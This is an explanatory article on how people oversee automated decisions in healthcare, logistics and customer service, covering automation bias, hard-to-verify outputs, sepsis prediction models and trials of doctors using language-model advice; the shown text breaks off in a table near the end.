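# Human oversight of automated decisions in healthcare, logistics and customer service

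## What does a person who oversees an automated decision do?

Human oversight of automated decisions is the assigned task of watching a system's outputs and stepping in when one is wrong. Here, an automated decision is a judgement about a particular case that a system either makes itself or recommends to a person who usually follows it. For example, a system may judge that a spot on a scan is a growth, that a parcel belongs in a certain bay, or that a customer does not qualify for a refund. An overseer is anyone assigned to catch the mistakes. Hospitals, warehouses, vehicle fleets, shops and contact centres all employ overseers, often under other job titles and alongside other duties.

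The work varies widely between settings. For example, an endoscopist examines a patient's bowel with a camera while software analyses the video and marks anything that resembles a growth. She looks at each marked spot and decides whether to remove it. She also has to find the growths that the software misses. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma (a benign growth that can turn into cancer) in 54.8% of patients examined with such software and 40.4% of those examined without it.

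A remote assistant sits in an office and answers questions from driverless cars. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes one such exchange. On 12 January 2026, a car operated by Waymo stopped in Austin, Texas, opposite a school bus that was loading children. The car sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. There was no crash, but the manoeuvre is illegal in Texas.

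The third overseer works in a contact centre. She reads transcripts of the previous day's conversations between customers and a chatbot and reports wrong or unsuitable answers. The most similar well-documented job is at a university. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors for three months as they reviewed the chat logs of an AI learning assistant used by 159 statistics students (*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*).

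### The steps of the task

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output and intervening when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. In practice, the person monitors by noticing and judging, and intervenes by deciding and acting. They then learn how the case turned out, a step that is easy to leave out of a job description.

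What an overseer notices depends on where she looks. The marks on the endoscopist's screen direct her to particular spots. The remote assistant gets a prompt only for scenes that the car's software has classed as doubtful. The transcript reviewer chooses which conversations to open, and she cannot notice anything in the rest.

To judge an output, the overseer has to verify it, which means finding out whether that particular output is correct. This requires some access to the ground truth, the fact that makes the output right or wrong. For example, a laboratory can examine and identify the tissue an endoscopist removed, and a person can see a school bus's signals on video if the picture is clear and current.

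The overseer then decides whether to override the system by replacing or stopping its output, weighing the harm that a wrong choice could do either way. An unnecessary removal carries some risk for the patient, and a car that waits for no reason blocks a street. Acting on the decision takes authority and a working control. According to Gaube and colleagues, an overseer needs both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the causal influence to change it. Remote assistants for self-driving cars have limited influence. They generally do not steer or brake but give guidance, approvals or clarifications, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 inquiry into seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo (2024) describes a question-and-answer exchange in which the car's software evaluates the assistant's input and keeps control of the driving.

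A conscientious overseer may work for months without learning the outcome of her judgements or whether they are any good. In the study by Faas and colleagues, tutors gave feedback on at least five conversations a week, but the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback first, and the research team used it only once to update the assistant. The tutors remained unsure whether their corrections mattered.

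The skill these steps require also depends on the aim of the oversight. Gaube and colleagues list three aims, in rising order of difficulty. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, she must spot inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy, she must correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, so that she and the system together do better than either would alone.

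### In the loop and on the loop

People in the field use the terms human "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them by whether the process would still produce a decision without the person. If it would not, she is in the loop. If it would, but she could have prevented or changed the result, she is on the loop. Faas and colleagues adopt this taxonomy and stress that the two roles differ in kind, not degree.

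A small change in design can move a worker from being in the loop to being on the loop. Suppose a chatbot drafts a refund decision. If the draft waits until a worker approves it, she is in the loop. If the system sends it after thirty seconds unless she objects, she is on the loop, although her screen may look much the same. When she is busy or at lunch, decisions wait in a queue under the first design but go out unreviewed under the second.

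The endoscopist is in the loop because the software marks growths but does not remove them. The assistant in Austin was in the loop for one question if the car would have stayed put without her answer. The car drove the rest of its route without her. Baum and Laux accept that the label applies to a person's position in a particular decision process, and that one person can hold several positions at once.

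A worker who clicks "approve" on every case without looking is still in the loop by the causal test, but she provides no oversight. For this reason, Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight" for people on the loop who are prepared and able to intervene. Everyday usage is wider, and employers expect people both in and on the loop to catch errors. But someone whose action keeps the process running is part of what needs checking, and she may lose the distance that checking requires. Baum and Laux suggest adding a separate overseer at another level, or designing the system to show when the worker's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

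People on the loop also differ in when they review outputs. In live review, which Baum and Laux call synchronous, the overseer can step in before the output takes effect, as when an operator watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard. In later, or asynchronous, review, the overseer reads logs after the event and can only improve future decisions. The distinction depends on whether the output has taken effect, not on how much time has passed. A batch of letters held overnight until someone has read it gets live review, but a chatbot answer can't be taken back once the customer has read it, even if that is two seconds after asking. The transcript reviewer and the tutors both do later review.

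Baum and Laux add an anticipatory form of oversight, in which a person sets limits beforehand and revises them with experience. Their example is emergency braking, which no human can correct in the moment, though someone can adjust how readily the brakes respond.

Large organisations often combine these forms. Gaube and colleagues describe three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. In the systemic layer, a designer watches for declining accuracy over many patients. In the compliance layer, a hospital officer can demand that the developer retrain the model.

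### Counting errors

Studies of oversight use a few terms to describe errors. In an invented example that illustrates them, software examines 1,000 images, 50 of which contain a growth.

| | Growth present | No growth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software marks the image | 45 (hits) | 95 (false alarms) | 140 |
| Software leaves it unmarked | 5 (misses) | 855 (correctly unmarked) | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

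Sensitivity is the share of real growths that the software marks (45 of 50, or 90%). Specificity is the share of growth-free images that it leaves unmarked (855 of 950, also 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of marks that are right (45 of 140, or about 32%).

In this example, software that is "90% accurate" on both counts is wrong two times out of three when it raises an alarm, because images without a growth far outnumber those with one. If only 10 images in 1,000 contained a growth, the same software would produce 9 hits and 99 false alarms, and the positive predictive value would drop to about 8%. An overseer would then have to dismiss eleven false alarms for every growth the software correctly marked.

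Results from actual screening follow the same pattern. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography that Sánchez summarises, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with standard reading by two radiologists, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. In an interim analysis of the trial, AI-supported screening led to 22 recalls and 6.1 detected cancers per 1,000 women, so only about 28% of the recalled women had cancer despite the high specificity. The figures for AI-supported screening measure radiologists and software together and do not separate the performance of each.

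The same terms apply to the overseer, whose task is to find the system's errors. Her hits are the wrong outputs she corrects, her misses are the wrong outputs she lets through, and her false alarms are the correct outputs she overrides. In the invented example, the software made 100 errors. An overseer who inspected only the marked images could, at best, correct the software's 95 false alarms, or 95% of its errors. She would miss all five growths that the software missed, because they are among the 860 images she did not inspect.

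### Automation bias and two failures that resemble it

Automation bias is a person's tendency to follow a system's wrong advice (a commission error) or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it (an omission error). The hiring paper *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, who describe using automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

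In an experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct software alerts cut participants' prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect alerting raised them by 86.6%. When the software gave no alert about a dangerous prescription, participants missed 28.7% more errors than a control group that had no software. The comparison shows that people could find more of these errors when they had no alerts to rely on. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when their shift is ending. The paper calls this automation complacency.

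People can also miss errors for reasons other than automation bias. If an endoscopist misses a flat growth that the software left unmarked, the patient's record would be the same for any of three causes. She may not have been following the situation because her attention was elsewhere. She may have seen an odd patch but deferred to the system because no mark appeared. Or she may have looked at the growth with full attention and no thought of the software, but failed to recognise it because she had lost the skill.

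The remedies would differ, because a calmer workload or a better display helps someone who has lost track of events but not someone who can no longer tell a growth from a fold. Showing the doctor the same footage with the software switched off would help to show whether she had deferred to it or lost the skill. She should now find the growth if she had only deferred, but would miss it again if she had lost the skill. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the failures reinforce one another, since long use of automation weakens both awareness of the situation and the skill to deal with it. Sánchez also treats automation bias and loss of unassisted skill as separate risks, and the evidence for the second is still limited.

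The wrong answer in Austin shows how hard it can be to tell such failures apart from outside. The NTSB account gives no reason for the assistant's "No". Senator Markey's office asked whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture, which would have left the assistant unable to follow the situation. It also asked whether the assistant held a US driving licence, a question about knowledge of the rules. Faster connections would solve the first problem but not the second.

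Some cases fall in between. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care doctor who has worked with a warning system for so long that her own sense of which patients are in danger now follows its patterns. She may overrule its alerts freely, but her judgement is no longer fully independent of the system she is checking.

### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known account of why oversight tends to weaken is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses process plants and gives some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, based her argument on earlier studies and observation of industry, and did not run an experiment of her own.

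A person who oversees an automated decision usually watches the system and takes over when it fails. The system's designer regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible, which leaves the operator with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate.

Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. An expert who has spent years watching the automatic controls may have lost this skill without noticing.

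Diagnosing a fault requires knowledge, which fades without use. People easily recall what they use often, and they build a working understanding of a process only by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for that practice. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills.

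The operator must also know what the process is doing at that moment. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have time to do this and acts on minimal information.

Monitoring an automated system does not keep a person ready to step in. According to vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited, even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone must notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. When a computer decides faster than a person can and uses more variables, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge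 whether the result seems acceptable.

Automation removes the routine practice that operators need for the rare occasions when they must take over. Something has already gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter load than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. She proposed a period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. She preferred automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. If a failure would unfold within seconds, no reliable automatic response existed and the consequences would be unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

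The argument applies more strongly to some overseers than to others. Bainbridge noted that an operator who deals with frequent alarms gets plenty of practice. An endoscopist handles the instrument in every procedure, so she keeps up her manual skill, but her skill at searching for growths is at risk. A remote assistant may answer questions all day but comes to each scene without having seen it develop, and so lacks the feel for the situation that the old plant operators came in early to get. A transcript reviewer does not have to take over from the chatbot. But if she was hired after it was introduced, she may never have handled customers' problems herself, and so may lack the skills that Bainbridge worried later generations of operators would not have.

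## Why are some automated decisions hard to check?

Even a skilled and attentive overseer may be unable to tell whether an output is correct. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), Gan and Gan argue that having reviewers in a process does not show that they can detect a given error. They propose naming the error first, then asking what independent evidence of it would remain if the usual automated check were unavailable. Several obstacles can keep an overseer from getting such evidence, and more than one may affect the same decision.

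### Truth that arrives late or never

When a radiologist and her software both pass a mammogram as clear, no one can tell that day whether they missed a cancer. If they did, it may appear later as an interval cancer, one found between two screening rounds. Researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial could report early on how many cancers the radiologists had found, but they had to wait for the interval cancers to learn about those the radiologists had missed. According to Sánchez, the interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading, so the software had not led to more interval cancers.

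By the time such a cancer appears, the radiologist has read thousands of other images and is unlikely to remember this one. The cancer doesn't prove that she made a mistake, because some tumours grow after the scan. Someone has to go back to the old image and judge whether the tumour was visible.

Other decisions are hard to check because nobody can observe what would have happened if the decision had been different. Many US health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use software to help choose the patients. If the software leaves out a woman who later needs emergency treatment, nobody can tell whether the programme would have kept her well. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the choice of patients as a question of cause and effect. Health systems avoid this question by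 assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and then predicting need.

Refused orders in shops can hide errors in the same way. If a retailer ships an order, it usually finds out eventually whether the payment was fraudulent. If its software blocks the order, an honest customer may buy elsewhere, and the retailer never learns that she would have paid. An overseer who learns from known outcomes therefore sees the frauds the software let through but few of the honest customers it turned away. The retailer could let a random selection of blocked orders through to estimate how many were honest, but a hospital can rarely justify a similar experiment with patients who may be in danger.

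### Errors too rare to meet

Suppose a supervisor in a parcel warehouse checks 300 of the sorting system's decisions, picked at random, and finds no mistakes. If the system were wrong 1% of the time, the chance of 300 correct decisions in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At the usual 95% level of confidence, she can rule out only error rates above about 1%. In a warehouse that sorts 50,000 parcels a day, a 1% error rate would send 500 of them to the wrong bay.

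The same reasoning gives the number of checks she needs to see a rare error. If the system makes one error in 1,000 decisions, the chance of seeing none in *n* checks is 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5% after about 3,000 checks, so she needs about that many for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. At a minute each, they would take 50 hours. The calculation also assumes that she recognises every error she sees. If she recognises only half, she needs about 6,000 checks.

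A low overall error rate can also hide a high rate in a small group. If 2% of parcels contain batteries, a system with an overall error rate of 1% could be misrouting half of those parcels. A random sample of 300 parcels would include only about six with batteries.

### Checks that take as much work as the decision

A contact-centre worker has to approve a chatbot's draft reply telling a customer that the warranty does not cover a broken pump. To find out whether the reply is right, she must read the warranty, look up the purchase and work out why the pump broke, which is the same work she would have done without the chatbot. If her employer gives her enough time for this, automation saves little. If she has time for only a glance because of her targets, she can check the tone and spelling but has to trust the decision.

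Doctors face the same difficulty with a proposed diagnosis. Sánchez suggests that the form of the output affects how hard it is to check. Software for mammography or colonoscopy marks a region, and the doctor can easily check the mark by looking there. A language model produces a conclusion in fluent prose, and checking it takes much the same reasoning as reaching a diagnosis independently. This difference could explain why marks on images helped doctors in trials, while access to GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, made little difference to 50 physicians who worked through written cases. They scored 76% with it and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%.

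The hypothesis is untested. The GPT-4 trial did not test why the physicians failed to benefit, and its researchers suggested other reasons, including poor prompting and a tendency to dismiss correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. The image trials also involved different tasks and measures of success, so the form of the output is only one possible cause. A direct test would give doctors the same findings in both forms and compare how long they took and how many wrong outputs they caught.

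Even if the hypothesis is right, cheap checking applies only to the marks and not to the growths that the software missed.

### Evidence left at the scene

The remote assistant who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin was in another state. Anyone standing in the street could have seen the bus's stop arms, but the assistant depended on what the car transmitted.

A human reviewer helps less when she has only the same evidence as the system. If dirt covers a self-driving car's camera, the software and the remote assistant both get a blurred picture of a bus ahead. The assistant can judge the picture for herself, but she has no other view of the street to check it against.

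A reviewer in customer service may be unable to check the facts behind an automated decision. When she reads a transcript in which a chatbot refused a refund for a damaged kettle, she can check whether it applied the shop's rules to the customer's description, but she cannot examine the kettle. If she reads the transcript a week later, the customer may have thrown the kettle away.

### Faults that show only across many cases

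A system can perform badly overall even if no single output looks unreasonable. The best-documented example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hospitals want a warning because patients do better when treatment starts early. In 2018, Epic Systems, a US company that supplies electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently.

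*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. When a score of 6 or more counted as an alert, the model had a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%. The approximate results per 1,000 hospitalisations were:

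| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model raises an alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| Model raises no alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The model flagged 22 of the 66 patients with sepsis. It also raised false alerts for 159 patients, about seven for every patient it flagged correctly.

A nurse who looked after 15 of these patients would, on average, have one with sepsis and about three with alerts. In most groups of that size, none of the alerts would be correct, and a patient with sepsis would have a two-in-three chance of never triggering one. The nurse could learn little about the model from these false alarms or a missed case, because even a good warning system misses some cases and, when an illness is uncommon, raises many false alarms.

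She would learn just as little from the patients without alerts. Sepsis occurred in 5.4% of them (44 of 819), compared with 6.6% of all patients. The difference, about one patient in 80, is too small to notice at a bedside.

Ordinary care also hid the model's failures. Doctors gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the patients the model missed, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Staff therefore had little reason to ask why there had been no alert. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, about one in every 38 patients with an alert.

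To measure all this, the researchers needed the records of every patient, including the thousands who never set off an alert. They also needed a rule for deciding who had sepsis, and that rule was part of a dispute with Epic over the model's area under the curve. This is the chance that the model scores a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan team found 0.63.

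According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis using billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Later evidence supports the lower figure. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found a combined figure of 0.65, although results varied greatly between hospitals.

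### Later versions of the sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. It did better than the first version on every measure, with an area under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, its positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, or three to seven false alerts for each true one. Those thresholds ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital cannot safely copy its setting from elsewhere. In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used the first version and 95 used the second.

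The first version of the sepsis tool used antibiotics as an input. A model that does this can pick up a doctor's existing suspicion of infection and appear to have predicted the illness, so its apparent accuracy depends partly on when it makes its predictions. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that, in an evaluation of 77,000 adults, the first version ranked patients with sepsis above those without it 87% of the time when researchers counted predictions from every stage of the stay. But a prediction late in the stay may come after the doctor needed it.

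Researchers can also get very different results by changing what they count. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently in three Boston-area hospitals, without adjusting it to local data. They first used the common method of taking each patient's highest score, counting only the eight hours before onset for those who developed sepsis. This gave an area under the curve of 0.86 and about six false alerts for each true one.

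They then assessed the scores hour by hour, checking each time whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The area under the curve fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. This method is closer to a nurse's experience, since nurses have to respond to an alert without knowing how the stay will end. The size of the drop may be specific to these hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues also found lower values when they assessed individual predictions, but the values stayed above 0.7 with locally adjusted models.

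The measured performance of a sepsis model also depends on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits. One definition identified 5,832 cases, another 3,881 and the third 2,366. The model's area under the curve ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across the definitions, although its scores were the same each time.

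Some of a model's worst misses may never be counted. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. If the model and the staff both failed to recognise a case and nobody treated it, the study did not count it as sepsis, so it did not count as a miss either.

### Spending as a stand-in for illness

The software that chose patients for extra care had a fault that was just as hard to see, even though doctors reviewed many of its choices. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues audited, patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For those above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked the patient's doctor to consider whether it would help.

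The researchers compared the scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The software used predicted future healthcare costs as a measure of illness. Because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients, so the software gave them lower scores. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in illness closed. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

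A doctor who reviewed one referral at a time could not have found the average difference of one condition between Black and White patients with the same score. Patients with high scores generally were ill, and individuals vary so much that a difference of that size does not stand out. She would have had to compare many patients from both groups. She also received no referrals for patients below the 55th percentile, so she could not correct their scores.

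Comparing the software's predictions with patients' later costs would not have exposed the problem either. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. The software predicted costs well, but costs were a poor measure of need. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a score that combined predicted costs with predicted illness. The new score reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

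## How often do people catch a wrong machine recommendation?

Researchers can count the errors people catch only in cases where they already know the right answer. They use old scans of patients whose later health they can look up, or invented patients with an agreed diagnosis, and supply advice that is wrong in some cases. In two such experiments on mammograms, readers typically caught fewer than half of the system's errors. People did better in other experiments, several of which found that doctors also lose accuracy when they ignore correct advice.

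### Wrong advice on scans

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

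| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When given 12 wrong suggestions, a very experienced radiologist gave the right grade about five times and an inexperienced one about twice. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that made an image look more suspicious than it was.

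The radiologists had a suggestion for every image, so the middle column shows their accuracy with a correct suggestion, not their unaided accuracy. The gap between the columns therefore combines any help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The experiment shows that radiologists at every level followed bad advice, but it doesn't measure how much better they would have done without suggestions.

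A smaller experiment on brain scans did compare readings with and without software. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 scans both ways. The software marks possible aneurysms, which are bulges in a blood vessel, and some of its marks were false alarms. On the scans with false alarms, inexperienced readers gave a normal rating in 19 of 30 readings without the software but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Experience seems to have protected these readers better than it protected the radiologists in the mammogram experiment. But 30 readings per group is very few, and a marked spot may be easier to dismiss than a grade for a whole image.

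Software can also mislead by leaving a cancer unmarked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 study of this by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and her colleagues. Ten mammogram readers from Britain's National Health Service assessed 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marks and scores suspicious regions. In the 14 cases where the tool had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the tool and 39% with it.

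Eye-tracking cameras showed that when readers used the tool on images with cancers it didn't mark, they fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 unaided, and for slightly less time. These changes are small compared with the drop in detection. The readers may have looked at many of the cancers and dismissed them because the tool hadn't marked them.

The tool also raised false alarms in 14 healthy cases. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these cases with the tool, compared with 21% unaided. The scores may have helped, since a mark that scores only 10 out of 100 could reassure a reader who already had doubts about the area. Alternatively, readers may have been less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would reduce false alarms but increase missed cancers. Because everyone did the unaided round first, the study cannot fully separate the effect of the tool from the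 effect of a second reading.

A press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) describes another eye-tracking study, in which AI support improved cancer detection and helped radiologists focus more on suspicious areas. The two findings are compatible because a mark that draws attention to one region helps if the cancer is there but can hurt if it is elsewhere.

People may follow wrong advice from a machine for much the same reasons they follow it from a colleague. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount with either label.

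### Wrong advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got the recommendations unchanged, while the other half got versions in which the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six cases.

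Doctors given the model's unchanged advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The advice was wrong in only half the cases, so if both groups did equally well on the other half, the errors lowered scores on the affected cases by about 28 points. Doctors were free to ignore the model, and about 70% in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

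The trial shows that trained doctors can still be misled. Training may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, and untrained doctors might have lost 14 points or 30. It also had no group working without the model, so it doesn't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

A better model would not change the basic result much, because the researchers chose the errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with ChatGPT-5.1, used the same method to test a warning display. The display improved doctors' scores by 7.6 points.

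### Correct advice that doctors do not use

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the GPT-4 trial mentioned in the previous section, in which access to the model made little difference to doctors' scores. The trial was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better, so the model may have helped a little. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the result may not apply to its successors.

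The model's age cannot be the whole explanation, however. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a second GPT-4 trial, in which 92 doctors chose how to manage patients rather than diagnosing them. With the model, they scored 6.5 points higher and spent about two minutes longer on each case.

Three more recent trials found larger gains:

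- *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* compared doctors in Pakistan who had all learned to use a language model, but only some of whom had access to one during the test.
- In *From Tool to Teammate*, the doctor and the AI each assessed a case independently. The AI then wrote a summary of where they agreed and disagreed.
- Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, used GPT-5 and difficult kidney cases. Doctors named up to three diagnoses, then saw the model's suggestions and could revise their answer.

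| Trial | Doctors | Without the model | With the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 50 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *The impact of large language models* | 58 | 42.6% | 71.4% | 11.5 points above doctors with the model |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | 70 | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who went first | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 97 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The trials used different cases and scoring, so only figures in the same row are comparable. In every row, doctors using the model scored lower than the model alone, although in *From Tool to Teammate* the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

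In the kidney trial, there were 178 responses in which the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong, which explains the lost accuracy. They had no answer key, and a correct suggestion that contradicts a doctor's own reasoning can look like a mistake.

In the same trial, only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after the doctor saw an incorrect suggestion. But the 69 appear to include answers for which the suggestion was also right, so wrong suggestions may have misled doctors more often than one time in 69. The wrong suggestions were the model's own mistakes, which may be easier or harder to spot than errors planted by researchers.

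Before they saw any suggestion, doctors in the trial's AI group were right in 25.4% of responses, compared with 37.2% for doctors who never got one. Chance could explain some of this gap. The doctors in the AI group may also have put less effort into their first answers because they knew help was coming. If so, comparing their answers before and after the suggestion exaggerates the model's benefit, and comparing the two groups is more reliable.

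Radiologists also underuse good advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The software alone outperformed 78% of them on one measure of accuracy, but the radiologists did not improve on average when they used it. Rajpurkar's team attributed this to "automation neglect", meaning that radiologists gave the software's output too little weight. Its advice helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the software's confidence was high, and it made radiologists less accurate when the software's confidence was low.

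### When a person improves on the system

A person and a system together can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the system alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) made both comparisons in a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. They expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

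On average, people working with a system beat people working alone by 0.64, but fell short of whichever was better alone, the person or the system, by 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that the combination beat people by 0.46 when they were better than the system, but fell short of the system by 0.54 when the system was better.

These averages cover very different experiments, most of which predate current language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which summarises the meta-analysis, reports that the overall loss disappeared among studies from 2022 and 2023. It also notes that combinations tended to lose accuracy on decisions but gain on creating content, such as text or images. Most oversight involves decisions.

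*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a later synthesis from the same research group, pooled 1,955 results and found that people and systems together beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of these results also included the system working alone, and in those the combination still fell short of the better of the two by 0.35. The margin of error put this loss between 0.18 and 0.52, so it may be no larger than in 2024. The other results don't show whether the person improved on the system or held it back.

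A short calculation helps explain why the stronger system tends to lose accuracy. Let *a* be the share of outputs the system gets right, *c* the share of its wrong outputs that the overseer corrects, and *s* the share of its right outputs that she replaces with a wrong answer. Together they are right in *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c* of cases. This is higher than *a* only if she corrects more outputs than she spoils, that is, if (1 − *a*)*c* > *as*.

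The table gives the break-even point for an overseer who corrects half of the system's errors.

| System's accuracy | Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Errors she corrects | Share of right outputs she can spoil before doing net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 250 | 125 | 16.7% |
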